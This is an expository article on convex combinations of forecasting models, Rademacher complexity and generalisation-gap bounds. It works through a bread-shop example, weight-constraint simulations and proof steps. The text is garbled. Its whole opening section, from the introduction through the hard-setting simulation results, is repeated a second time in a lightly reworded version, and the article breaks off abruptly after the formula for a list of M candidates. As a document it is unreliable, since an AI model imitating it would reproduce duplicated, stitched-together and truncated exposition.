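# Convex combinations of forecasting models: complexity, the generalisation gap and accuracy in finite samples

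## Combining forecasts: the setting, the weights and the argument

A combined forecast merges the predictions of several models into one, most often as a weighted average. If the weights are non-negative and sum to one, the average is a convex combination. Such averages are common in retail, energy, economics and epidemiology. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reports that 13.8 per cent of the forecasting papers listed in the Web of Science for 2021 were about forecast combination.

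Combinations of forecasting models often predict better than the individual models. One explanation comes from statistical learning theory, which studies how much a predictor's accuracy on past data can overstate its accuracy on new data. Convex weights give the forecaster many more predictors to choose from, but by a standard measure the larger set is no more complex than the original, so the extra choice should not increase the risk of overfitting. If that is right, a forecaster with only a short record of data has little reason to pick a single model.

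The practice is older than this theory. Francis Galton visited an ox-weighing competition in 1906 and found that the average of 787 guesses was very close to the animal's weight. The modern literature starts with a 1969 article by J. M. Bates and Clive Granger, reprinted in a volume of Granger's papers as *The Combination of Forecasts* (2001). They combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using weights derived from each set's past errors, and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, also places Reid's papers of 1968 and 1969 at the start of the field.

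When most statisticians and businessmen had two forecasts of the same event, they tried to find out which was better and discarded the other. Bates and Granger wrote that this may make sense for someone who wants to understand the process, but is unwise for someone who wants a good forecast, because the discarded forecast nearly always contains some independent information. It may use variables that the other ignores, or it may assume a different form for the relationship between the same variables. They conceded that in the second case a combination need not beat the better of the two forecasts.

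### Loss, risk and the generalisation gap

Suppose a forecaster has $M$ candidate models $f_1,\dots,f_M$. Each turns the information $x$ available on some date into a prediction $f_j(x)$ of an outcome $y$. The models were fitted on earlier data, and the forecaster takes them as given. The forecaster then uses $n$ past observations $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$ to decide how to use the models.

A loss function $\ell$ puts a number on each mistake; squared error, $(f(x)-y)^2$, is the usual one. The risk of a predictor is its expected loss on new data, and its training error is its average loss on the $n$ observations:

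$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)],\qquad \hat R(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

The generalisation gap is the risk minus the training error, $R(f)-\hat R(f)$. The forecaster cares about the risk but can see only the training error, and so needs to know how large the gap might be. Risk has to be defined differently for time series, and *Rademacher Complexity of Stationary Sequences* (2011) defines it as the expected loss on the next observation given all the earlier ones. The arithmetic is simpler when the observations are independent.

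A shop sells either 10 or 14 loaves of bread each day, with equal probability and independently from day to day. Model A forecasts 12 every day and model B forecasts 10. Under squared loss, A's loss is always 4, so its risk is 4. B's loss is 0 when the shop sells 10 loaves and 16 when it sells 14, so its risk is 8. The forecaster doesn't know the sales probabilities or the models' risks, and has seen five days of sales: 10, 10, 14, 10, 10. The convex combination with the lowest training error on those days puts weight 0.4 on A and 0.6 on B, so it forecasts 10.8.

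| Predictor | Training error | Risk | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (forecasts 12) | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| Model B (forecasts 10) | 3.20 | 8.00 | 4.80 |
| Fitted combination (forecasts 10.8) | 2.56 | 5.44 | 2.88 |

B had a lucky week. The forecaster who selects the model with the lowest training error picks B and doubles the risk.

The forecaster had three options. The first was to fix a model before looking at the data. A fixed model has no systematic generalisation gap, because its training error averages out to its risk over many samples, but the forecaster has to know which model to fix, since A has a risk of 4 and B has a risk of 8. The second was to select a model using the data. Selection picks the worse model, B, in weeks with four or five days of 10 loaves. These weeks have probability 6/32, so the average risk of selection over all possible weeks is 4.75. The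 third was to combine the models. Fitting convex weights afresh to each possible week gives an average risk of 4.40.

In this example, combining beats selecting, even though the best predictor available is a single model. Equal weights, which need no data, forecast 11 and have a risk of 5, worse than both fitted methods. These rankings depend on the numbers in the example. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, notes that the simple average has often overshadowed the theoretically optimal weights in practice.

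Selecting a model and fitting weights are both forms of empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the predictor with the lowest training error in some class. They differ only in the class. Both are compared with the oracle, the predictor in the class with the lowest true risk. In the bread example, the oracle is model A whether the class contains only the single models or all their convex combinations.

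### Four sets of weights

Write the combination as $f_w(x)=\sum_j w_j f_j(x)$. The forecaster can choose the weights from four sets, each of which contains the one before:

- single candidates, where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0;
- convex weights, which are non-negative and sum to one;
- weights that sum to one but may be negative;
- unrestricted weights.

The convex combinations of the candidates form their convex hull, and the combinations whose weights need only sum to one form their affine hull.

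An example with two models and two dates can show these sets of forecasts on a graph. The first model predicts 1 on the first date and 0 on the second, and the second model predicts 0 and then 1. With the prediction for the first date on the horizontal axis and the prediction for the second on the vertical, the models are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a combination with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ is the point $(w_1,w_2)$. Choosing a single model gives only the two points. Convex weights give the straight segment between them, weights that sum to one give the whole line through them, and unrestricted weights give the whole plane.

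The two outcomes also form a point, and a predictor's training error is half its squared distance from that point. So fitting the weights means finding the point in the permitted set nearest to the outcomes.

| Weights | Shape | Lowest training error, outcomes 0.8 and 0.4 | Lowest training error, outcomes 1.3 and −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single candidates | Two points | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Convex | Segment | 0.01 | 0.05 |
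| Sum to one | Line | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Unrestricted | Plane | 0 | 0 |

With outcomes of 0.8 and 0.4, the nearest point on the line is (0.7, 0.3). It lies between the two models, so convex weights can reach it and allowing negative weights would not improve the fit. With outcomes of 1.3 and −0.1, the nearest point is (1.2, −0.2), which lies beyond the first model. Convex weights cannot reach it, so the best convex combination is the first model itself. *Simple Inference on a Simplex-Valued Weight* (Canen and Song, 2025) treats forecast combination as minimising average squared error over convex weights, and notes that the best weights may fall on an edge or a corner of the set. At a corner, combining the models amounts to selecting one of them.

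The zeros in the last row are no evidence of accuracy on the third date, because the plane contains every possible pair of outcomes. Unrestricted weights on these two models would fit two coin tosses as perfectly as two real dates. Convex weights are limited to the segment, so they cannot fit every pair.

### What the constraints buy and what they cost

An identity shows what summing to one achieves. The error of the combination is

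$$\sum_j w_j f_j-y=\sum_j w_j\,(f_j-y)+\Big(\sum_j w_j-1\Big)\,y .$$

When the weights sum to one, the last term vanishes and the combined error is the weighted sum of the candidates' errors. If every candidate is unbiased (its errors average zero), so is the combination. Weights of 0.5 and 0.6 on two unbiased forecasts of a quantity that averages 100 would give forecasts averaging 110. Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025) also use the identity in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* to make a point they trace to Diebold. When the weights don't sum to one, the leftover multiple of $y$ carries the outcome's dependence on its past into the forecast errors, where a forecaster does not want it.

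The result holds for weights that are independent of the forecasts. Estimated weights can covary with the forecasts they multiply, which may reintroduce some bias. Unbiased candidates are also a strong assumption, though classical combination theory often relies on it, as *From Many Models, One* (2025) points out. In 1984, Granger and Ramanathan proposed dropping both this assumption and the requirement that the weights sum to one. They added a constant to the combination to absorb any steady bias and left the sum of the weights unrestricted. On forecasts of quarterly hog prices, they found this better than weights that sum to one, both within the sample and outside it. Their method could not do worse within the sample, because it searches a larger set of combinations, so only the result outside the sample tests whether it forecasts better.

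If the weights are non-negative and sum to one, the combined forecast lies between the lowest and highest candidate forecasts. With forecasts of 102 and 105, for example, any such weights give a result from 102 to 105. Non-negativity alone is not enough, since weights of 1 and 1 would give 207.

That is a drawback if the truth is 100, because both models forecast too high and no convex combination can do better than 102. Weights of 5/3 and −2/3 would give exactly 100. But if the same two models forecast 110 and 100 on the next date, those weights give about 117, which is higher than both forecasts.

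How often the candidate forecasts err on the same side therefore matters a good deal. Bates and Granger already wanted forecasts that fall on opposite sides of the truth, so that their errors cancel. Wang and colleagues think this is rare in practice, because forecasters usually build the candidates with similar methods and overlapping information.

Zou and colleagues analyse the general trade-off in restricting the weights. When the weights are chosen to minimise training error, a smaller set of allowed weights can never lower that error. If the expected outcome is a linear combination of the forecasts, a smaller set also tends to increase bias. However, restricting the weights improves the worst case. The upper bound they derive for the expected squared error of a convex combination does not grow directly with the number of weights, but the bound does grow if each weight lies between 0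 and 1 with no condition on their sum. There is no upper bound if the weights are unrestricted or only have to sum to one.

Simulations by Zou and colleagues show both sides of the trade-off. They generated 10,000 observations of an outcome equal to a linear function of a set of regressors plus noise, and built candidate models that each used at most three or four of those regressors. In the easy setting, the regressors were independent and normally distributed, and no two models shared any. In the hard setting, the regressors had very heavy tails and the models overlapped. The table gives average squared errors for weights fitted by least squares.

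| Weights | Easy: training | Easy: new data | Hard: training | Hard: new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 1.01 | 1.02 | 7.97 | 483 |
| Sum to one | 1.04 | 1.06 | 9.01 | 397 |
| Each between 0 and 1, any sum | 1.01 | 1.02 | 34.4 | 22.6 |
| Convex | 6.10 | 6.18 | 48.0 | 28.7 |

In the easy setting, convex weights do about six times worse than unconstrained weights, largely because of the design. Each of the eleven candidates predicts only its own part of the outcome, and the parts add up, so the right weight on each is close to one and the right total is close to eleven. Convex weights must total one, so they average the forecasts instead of adding them. Forecasters seldom combine models of this kind (two forecasts of national output both try to predict all of it), so the figure of 6.18 is a poor guide to how much accuracy convex weights usually lose.

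The hard setting illustrates the generalisation gap. Unrestricted weights had the lowest average error on the training data, at 7.97, but their error rose to 483 on new data. Convex weights had the highest training error, but their error on new data was only 28.7. I would not rely on the exact numbers, because the regressors have infinite variance and a few extreme dates can dominate any of these averages. This is presumably also why convex weights did better on new data than on the training data.

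## Combining forecasts: the setting, the weights and the argument

A combined forecast merges the predictions of several models into one, usually by taking a weighted average. If the weights are non-negative and sum to one, the average is a convex combination. Such averages are common in retail, energy, economics and epidemiology. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reports that 13.8 per cent of the forecasting papers listed in the Web of Science for 2021 were about forecast combination.

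Combinations of forecasting models often predict better than the individual models. One explanation comes from statistical learning theory, which studies how much a predictor's accuracy on past data can overstate its accuracy on new data. Convex weights let the forecaster choose from many more predictors, but by a standard measure the larger set is no more complex than the original, so the added choice should not increase the risk of overfitting. If this is right, a forecaster with few past observations has little reason to pick a single model.

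The practice is older than this theory. At an ox-weighing competition in 1906, Francis Galton found that the average of 787 guesses came very close to the animal's weight. The modern literature starts with a 1969 article by J. M. Bates and Clive Granger, reprinted in a volume of Granger's papers as *The Combination of Forecasts* (2001). They combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using weights derived from the past errors of each, and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, places both their article and Reid's papers of 1968 and 1969 at the start of the field.

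Bates and Granger observed that most statisticians and businessmen, given two forecasts of the same event, tried to find out which was better and discarded the other. They wrote that this may make sense for someone who wants to analyse the process, but is unwise for someone who wants a good forecast, because the discarded forecast nearly always contains some independent information. It may use variables that the other leaves out, or assume a different form for the relationship between the variables. They conceded that in the second case a combination does not necessarily beat the better of the two forecasts.

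### Loss, risk and the generalisation gap

Suppose a forecaster has $M$ candidate models $f_1,\dots,f_M$. Each turns the information $x$ available on some date into a prediction $f_j(x)$ of an outcome $y$. The models were fitted on earlier data, and the forecaster takes them as given. The forecaster must decide how to use them, based on $n$ past observations $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$.

A loss function $\ell$ puts a number on each mistake; squared error, $(f(x)-y)^2$, is the usual one. The risk of a predictor is its expected loss on new data, and its training error is its average loss on the $n$ observations:

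$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)],\qquad \hat R(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

The generalisation gap is the difference $R(f)-\hat R(f)$ between the risk and the training error. The forecaster cares about the risk but can see only the training error, so it matters how large the gap could be. The definition of risk needs adjusting for time series, and *Rademacher Complexity of Stationary Sequences* (2011) defines it as the expected loss on the next observation given the earlier ones. The arithmetic is simpler when the observations are independent.

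Suppose a shop sells either 10 or 14 loaves each day, with equal probability and independently from day to day. Model A forecasts 12 every day and model B forecasts 10. Under squared loss, A's loss is 4 every day, so its risk is 4. B's loss is 0 or 16 with equal probability, so its risk is 8. The forecaster does not know the probabilities or the risks and has seen five days of sales, which were 10, 10, 14, 10 and 10. The convex combination with the lowest training error on those days puts weight 0.4 on A and 0.6 on B, so it forecasts 10.8.

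| Predictor | Training error | Risk | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (forecasts 12) | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| Model B (forecasts 10) | 3.20 | 8.00 | 4.80 |
| Fitted combination (forecasts 10.8) | 2.56 | 5.44 | 2.88 |

B had the lower training error that week by chance. A forecaster who selects the model with the lower training error therefore picks B, whose risk is twice that of A.

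The forecaster could instead have fixed a model before looking at the data. A fixed model has no systematic gap, since over many samples its training error averages out to its risk, but the forecaster has to choose between A, whose risk is 4, and B, whose risk is 8, without the data. Selecting on the data uses that evidence but sometimes picks B. This happens in weeks with four or five days of 10 loaves, which have probability 6/32, so the average risk of selection over all possible weeks is 4.75. Combining, with convex weights fitted afresh to each possible week, has an average risk of 4.40.

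So combining beats selecting here, even though the best predictor available is a single model. Other numbers would give other rankings. Equal weights need no data. In the bread example they forecast 11 and have a risk of 5, which is worse than both fitted methods. In practice, though, the simple average has often outperformed the theoretically optimal weights, as Elliott (2011) notes in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*.

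Selecting a model and fitting weights are both forms of empirical risk minimisation, which picks the predictor with the lowest training error in a class. They differ only in the class used. The benchmark for both is the oracle, the choice that someone who knew the true risks would make. For the shop, the oracle is model A, whether the class contains only the single candidates or all their convex weightings.

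### Four sets of weights

Write the combination as $f_w(x)=\sum_j w_j f_j(x)$. The forecaster can choose the weights from four sets, each of which contains the one before:

- single candidates, where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0;
- convex weights, which are non-negative and sum to one;
- weights that sum to one but may be negative;
- unrestricted weights.

The predictors that convex weights can produce form the convex hull of the candidates. If the weights must sum to one but can be negative, the predictors form the affine hull.

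We can draw these sets of combinations using two models and two dates. The first model predicts 1 on the first date and 0 on the second, and the second model predicts 0 and then 1. If we plot the prediction for the first date on the horizontal axis and the prediction for the second on the vertical, the models are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a combination with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ is the point $(w_1,w_2)$. Choosing a single model gives only the two points. Convex weights give the straight segment between them, weights that sum to one give the whole line through them, and unrestricted weights give the whole plane.

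The two outcomes also form a point, and any predictor's training error is half its squared distance from that point. Fitting the weights means finding the point in the permitted set that is nearest to the outcomes.

| Weights | Shape | Lowest training error, outcomes 0.8 and 0.4 | Lowest training error, outcomes 1.3 and −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single candidates | Two points | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Convex | Segment | 0.01 | 0.05 |
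| Sum to one | Line | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Unrestricted | Plane | 0 | 0 |

With outcomes of 0.8 and 0.4, the nearest point on the line is (0.7, 0.3). It lies between the two models, so convex weights reach it and allowing negative weights would not improve the fit. With outcomes of 1.3 and −0.1, the nearest point is (1.2, −0.2), which lies beyond the first model and cannot be reached with convex weights. The best convex combination is then the first model alone. This is a corner of the set of convex weights, where combining is the same as selecting one model. Canen and Song (2025), in *Simple Inference on a Simplex-Valued Weight*, treat forecast combination as minimising average squared error over convex weights, and note more generally that the best weights may fall on an edge or a corner of the set.

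The plane contains every possible pair of outcomes, so unrestricted weights on these two models would fit any two outcomes exactly, even two coin tosses. The zeros in the last row are therefore no evidence about the third date. Convex weights can fit a pair exactly only if it lies on the segment.

### What the constraints buy and what they cost

An identity shows what summing to one achieves. The error of the combination is

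$$\sum_j w_j f_j-y=\sum_j w_j\,(f_j-y)+\Big(\sum_j w_j-1\Big)\,y .$$

When the weights sum to one, the last term vanishes, leaving only the candidates' weighted errors. If every candidate is unbiased, with errors that average zero, the combination is unbiased too. Weights of 0.5 and 0.6 on two unbiased forecasts of a quantity that averages 100 would instead give forecasts averaging 110. In *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*, Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025) also use the identity to make a point they trace to Diebold, that when the weights do not sum to one, the remaining multiple of $y$ carries the outcome's dependence on its own past into the forecast errors.

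This holds for weights that are independent of the forecasts. Estimated weights can covary with the forecasts they multiply, which may reintroduce some bias. Unbiasedness of the candidates is also a strong assumption, though classical combination theory often makes it, as *From Many Models, One* (2025) points out. In 1984, Granger and Ramanathan proposed adding a constant to the combination, which absorbs any steady bias, and no longer requiring the weights to sum to one. On forecasts of quarterly hog prices, this did better than weights that sum to one, both in and out of sample. The in-sample improvement was to be expected because their method searches a larger set of combinations, so the out-of-sample result is the better test of the method.

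When the weights are non-negative and sum to one, the combined forecast lies between the lowest and highest candidate forecasts. Non-negativity alone does not guarantee this, since weights of 1 and 1 on forecasts of 102 and 105 give 207. With both constraints, the result stays between 102 and 105, however badly the forecaster estimates the weights.

A convex combination of two forecasts always lies between them. If the models forecast 102 and 105 and the truth is 100, the closest a convex combination can get is 102. Weights of 5/3 and −2/3 would give exactly 100. But if the same two models forecast 110 and 100 on the next date, those weights give about 117, well above both forecasts.

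Bates and Granger already wanted forecasts that fall on opposite sides of the actual value, so that their errors cancel. Wang and colleagues think this is rare in practice, because forecasters usually build the candidate forecasts with similar methods and overlapping information.

Zou and colleagues analyse the general trade-off in restricting the weights to a smaller set. The restriction can never lower the minimum training error, and it tends to add bias if the expected outcome really is a linear combination of the forecasts, but it improves the worst case. They derive an upper bound on the expected squared error of a convex combination. If each weight lies between 0 and 1 but the weights can have any sum, part of that bound is multiplied by the number of candidate forecasts. For unrestricted weights, and for weights that only have to sum to one, their method gives no finite upper bound.

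Zou and colleagues simulated 10,000 observations of an outcome that depends linearly on a set of regressors, plus noise, and built candidate models that each used at most four of the regressors. In the easy setting, the regressors were independent and normally distributed, and no two models shared any. In the hard setting, the regressors had very heavy tails and the models shared some of them. The table gives average squared errors for weights they fitted by least squares.

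| Weights | Easy: training | Easy: new data | Hard: training | Hard: new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 1.01 | 1.02 | 7.97 | 483 |
| Sum to one | 1.04 | 1.06 | 9.01 | 397 |
| Each between 0 and 1, any sum | 1.01 | 1.02 | 34.4 | 22.6 |
| Convex | 6.10 | 6.18 | 48.0 | 28.7 |

In the easy setting, convex weights do about six times worse than no constraint, largely because of the design. Each of the eleven candidates predicts only its own part of the outcome, and the parts add up, so the right weight on each is close to one and the right total is close to eleven. Convex weights average the forecasts when they should be summed. Forecasters seldom combine models of that kind (two forecasts of national output both aim at the whole of it), so the figure of 6.18 is a poor guide to how much accuracy is usually lost by using convex weights.

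In the hard setting, unrestricted weights had the lowest error on the training data, 7.97, but their error on new data was 483, a generalisation gap of 475. Convex weights had the highest training error, and their error on new data was 28.7. The exact numbers are not very reliable, because the regressors follow a distribution with infinite variance and a few extreme dates can dominate any of these averages. This is presumably also why convex weights had a lower error on new data than on the training data.

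In the third row, weights between 0 and 1 with no condition on their sum had a lower error on new data than convex weights in both settings. The same was true in the fourteen other settings that Zou and colleagues tried. In these simulations, the protection came from bounding each weight, and also forcing the weights to sum to one increased the error. Canen and Song report that the value of restricting forecasters to convex weights is still disputed, and that defenders of the restriction point to the lower variability of the resulting forecast.

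### The argument in four steps

Learning theory offers a different defence, one that concerns the generalisation gap directly. It runs as follows.

1. The convex hull contains every candidate, so the risk of its best member is no higher than the risk of the best candidate.
2. The hull has the same Rademacher complexity as the set of candidates. (Rademacher complexity is how well the best-fitting member of a class matches random plus and minus signs on the sample, on average.)
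3. Rademacher complexity bounds the generalisation gap.
4. So a combination fitted by empirical risk minimisation comes with the same guarantee on its gap as a candidate selected from the set, and the lowest error it could attain is no higher and often lower.

The following sections test each step separately. The first step is the safest, since the minimum over a set cannot exceed the minimum over any of its subsets. However, enlarging the set may not reduce the minimum. In the bread example, the best member of the hull is model A. The best member is also a single candidate when all candidates err in the same direction on every date and their ranking by size of error never changes.

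The standard reference for the middle steps is Bartlett and Mendelson's *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (2002), which proves general risk bounds in terms of these complexities and shows how to bound the complexity of a class of combinations by that of the classes being combined. In applied work on forecasting electricity demand, *A multi-source data power load forecasting method using attention mechanism-based parallel cnn-gru* (2024) uses Rademacher complexity to argue that models running in parallel generalise better than a single one.

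This conclusion has three limits. It compares fitting convex weights with selecting among the $M$ candidates, and a model fixed in advance has a tighter guarantee than either because its class has only one member. The guarantee is also only an upper bound on the generalisation gap, so two predictors with the same bound can have very different gaps, as A and the fitted combination did over the shop's five days. Finally, the lower attainable error is that of the oracle weights, which the forecaster has to estimate from the same $n$ observations.

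A random forest grows many decision trees, each on a random resample of the data, and averages them with equal weights. Buschjäger and Morik (2021), in *There is no Double-Descent in Random Forests*, accept the theorem but doubt its use as an explanation. They start from a bound by Cortes, Mohri and Syed for convex combinations of classifiers, in which the complexity term is the weighted average of the members' complexities, and conclude that an ensemble is no more likely to overfit than each of its members.

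Buschjäger and Morik then compared single trees with forests of 256 trees on five datasets. As the permitted size of the trees grew, the test error of a single tree fell and then rose again on four of the five datasets, which is a sign of overfitting. The forests' test error rose slightly on one. The forests had the higher estimated complexity on four of the five datasets, so the less complex predictor was usually the one that overfitted. The complexity estimates come from a formula that uses the number of nodes and features and is derived from an upper bound, and the formula may account for part of the mismatch. Buschjäger and Morik conclude that complexity does not predict how well a forest performs, and that the training algorithm matters more than theorists had thought.

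## Rademacher complexity and how it bounds the generalisation gap

When a forecaster picks whichever of several models best fits past data, the training error of that model is partly luck, and luck can have a larger effect when the models differ more. Rademacher complexity measures how large that effect can be. It replaces the real outcomes with coin tosses, which no model can predict, and measures how well the best-fitting model matches them.

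### Matching random signs

Take a class $\mathcal G$ of functions and a sample $S=(z_1,\dots,z_n)$. Toss a fair coin for each observation and record a sign $\sigma_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$. The match between a function $g$ and the signs is $\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_i g(z_i)$, which is large when $g$ is high where the sign is plus and low where it is minus. The empirical Rademacher complexity is the best match in the class, averaged over all sign patterns. The expected Rademacher complexity also averages over samples of size $n$:

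$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(\mathcal G)=\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,g(z_i)\Big],\qquad \mathfrak R_n(\mathcal G)=\mathbb E_S\big[\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(\mathcal G)\big].$$

The symbol sup stands for the maximum, or for the least upper bound if an infinite class has no maximum.

For the two models plotted earlier as the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), the calculation fits in a small table.

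| Signs | Match of (1, 0) | Match of (0, 1) | Better match |
|---|---|---|---|
| +, + | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| +, − | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| −, + | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −, − | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The last column averages 0.25, which is the complexity of the pair. Each model on its own averages zero, so the 0.25 comes entirely from choosing between the models after seeing the signs. A class that contains every pattern of plus and minus ones can match any signs perfectly, so it has complexity 1.

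Authors define the measure in slightly different ways. Bartlett and Mendelson take the absolute value of the sum and multiply by $2/n$. *A Refined Generalization Analysis for Extreme Multi-class Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) keeps the absolute value but uses $1/n$. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, use $1/n$ and no absolute value. The choice of definition changes the values for the two models above.

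| Convention | Model (1, 0) alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|
| No absolute value, factor 1/n | 0 | 0.25 |
| Absolute value, factor 1/n | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Absolute value, factor 2/n | 1 | 1 |

With the absolute value, a model also scores well by getting every sign wrong, and in this example one model scores as high as two. The formulas below use the first convention, which gives any single model a complexity of zero. This is consistent with the fact that a model fixed in advance has no systematic generalisation gap.

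### From random signs to the gap

A four-step proof connects the random signs to forecasting errors, even though the signs are unrelated to the quantities being forecast. The proof deals first with losses and then with predictions. Let $\mathcal F$ be the class of predictors and $\ell\circ\mathcal F$ the class of their losses, which contains one function $(x,y)\mapsto\ell(f(x),y)$ for each $f\in\mathcal F$.

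**Take the largest gap.** The forecaster chooses a predictor using the data, which makes its gap hard to analyse directly. But whichever predictor the forecaster chooses, its gap cannot exceed the largest gap in the class,

$$\Gamma(S)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big[R(f)-\hat R(f)\big].$$

**Add a ghost sample.** Imagine a second sample $S'$ of $n$ new observations from the same source. The forecaster never sees it. The average loss of $f$ on $S'$, written $\hat R'(f)$, has expectation $R(f)$, so it can stand in for the risk. The average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages, because a predictor picked after seeing $S'$ can exploit the accidents of $S'$. Hence

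$$\mathbb E\,\Gamma(S)\le \mathbb E_{S,S'}\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big[\hat R'(f)-\hat R(f)\big].$$

**Swap observations at random.** The right-hand side compares two samples of the same kind. Exchanging the third observation of $S$ with the third of $S'$ reverses the sign of one difference in losses. It doesn't change the probabilities of anything, because the observations are independent and have the same distribution. So the forecaster could toss a coin for each pair and swap on tails, and the expectation would stay the same. The coin tosses are the random signs:

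$$\mathbb E\sup_{f}\frac1n\sum_i\big[\ell'_i(f)-\ell_i(f)\big]=\mathbb E\sup_{f}\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_i\big[\ell'_i(f)-\ell_i(f)\big],$$

where $\ell_i(f)$ and $\ell'_i(f)$ are the losses of $f$ on the $i$-th observation of each sample.

**Separate the two samples.** The best match for the difference is no larger than the best match for $\ell'$ plus the best match for $-\ell$, since the two maxima may use different predictors. Reversing all the signs leaves their distribution unchanged, so each part averages $\mathfrak R_n(\ell\circ\mathcal F)$. Therefore

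$$\mathbb E\,\Gamma(S)\le 2\,\mathfrak R_n(\ell\circ\mathcal F).$$

The same bound limits how much accuracy the forecaster can lose by choosing the predictor with the lowest training error. That predictor's training error is no higher than the oracle's, and the oracle's expected training error equals its risk. So the expected risk of the chosen predictor exceeds the oracle's risk by at most $\mathbb E\,\Gamma(S)$.

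The bread shop example shows how much each step loosens the bound. Over all possible five-day weeks, the model with the lower training error has an average gap of 1.00. The larger of the two models' gaps averages 1.50. Twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses is 3.25, so the bound holds but is a little over three times the average gap the forecaster faces.

### From an average to a probability

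McDiarmid's inequality turns a result about the average over many samples into one that holds with high probability for the single sample available in practice. If a quantity depends on $n$ independent observations, and changing only observation $i$ changes it by at most $c_i$, then the probability that it exceeds its mean by $t$ or more is at most $\exp(-2t^2/\sum_i c_i^2)$.

Suppose all losses lie between 0 and $b$. Changing one observation then moves every training error by at most $b/n$, so the largest gap also moves by at most $b/n$. McDiarmid's inequality gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

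$$R(f)\le\hat R(f)+2\,\mathfrak R_n(\ell\circ\mathcal F)+b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}\qquad\text{for every } f\in\mathcal F.$$

Because the bound holds for every predictor in the class, the forecaster can look at the data, choose one in any way, and still rely on the inequality.

For losses between 0 and 1 and 95 per cent confidence, the last term is 0.12 with 100 observations and 0.04 with 1,000. In the shop example, losses go up to 16 and there are only five days of data, so the last term is 8.8 and the whole bound on the gap is 12. The gap in that example cannot exceed 8, so the bound is useless at this sample size. With 1,000 days, the complexity term would be about 0.23 and the last term about 0.62. The bound would then be about 0.85, small enough to distinguish two models whose risks are 4 and 8.

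Bartlett and Mendelson prove several bounds of this form. For classifiers that answer plus or minus one, the error rate on new data exceeds the training error rate by at most half their complexity plus $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$. Their more general theorem covers any loss between 0 and 1, which the forecaster can replace with a more convenient cost that is never smaller. Its final term is larger, at $\sqrt{8\ln(2/\delta)/n}$. With 100 observations and 95 per cent confidence, that term is 0.54, compared with 0.12 in the bound for classifiers. Part of the increase arises because the proof subtracts the cost of predicting zero from every cost and must then bound the subtracted part separately.

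They also study a relative of Rademacher complexity that doesn't use random signs. It splits the sample in two and measures the largest difference between the halves in the average of any function in the class. If some model can do very well on the first half and poorly on the second, the training error is an unreliable guide to the error on new data.

The expected complexity depends on the unknown distribution of the data, so a forecaster cannot calculate it. The empirical version needs only the sample, and *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes that using it makes the bound slightly looser. Bartlett and Mendelson show that even one random draw of the signs gives an estimate that becomes more reliable as $n$ grows. But their guarantee is weak in small samples. For functions between −1 and 1, it takes about 2,950 observations to ensure an error below 0.1 on their scale with 95 per cent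 probability. The computation can be hard for large classes, since each sign pattern requires solving a new optimisation problem. For a list of $M$ candidate forecasts, each problem involves comparing $M$ numbers.

### From losses to predictions

So far the complexity is that of the losses, but the theorem about convex hulls concerns predictions. The difference matters because the squared loss of an average forecast is not the average of the squared losses. A result known as Talagrand's contraction lemma connects the two. If changing a prediction by one unit never changes the loss by more than $L$ units, then

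$$\mathfrak R_n(\ell\circ\mathcal F)\le L\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F).$$

The proof replaces losses with predictions one observation at a time. It starts by averaging over the first observation's sign while holding the other signs fixed. The first observation then enters only through the difference between the losses of two predictors, one paired with the plus sign and one with the minus sign. That difference is at most $L$ times the difference between their predictions, so replacing the loss with $L$ times the prediction cannot lower the best match. The same replacement works for each remaining observation in turn.

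For absolute error, $L=1$ whatever the outcomes. Squared error has no such constant in general, because its slope is twice the size of the error and grows without limit if outcomes can be arbitrarily large. When a forecast is off by 100 units, for example, changing it by one unit changes the loss by about 200. If no error can exceed $B$ in size, $L=2B$ works. Bounded outcomes and predictions guarantee such a $B$, and they also bound the losses, which McDiarmid's inequality requires.

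In the shop, no forecast is wrong by more than 4 loaves, so $L=8$. The two models' predictions have complexity 0.375, so the bound on the average largest gap is $2\times8\times0.375=6$. This is larger than the 3.25 we got by working directly with the losses, because contraction uses the steepest slope everywhere, even on days when the forecast is nearly right.

Bartlett and Mendelson include the absolute value in their definition of Rademacher complexity, so they need the loss to be zero at a prediction of zero, and their constant is $2L$.

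### A list of M candidates

If the class is a list of $M$ candidates whose predictions all lie between $-b$ and $b$, there is a simple formula:

$$\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)\le b\sqrt{\frac{2\ln M}{n}}.$$

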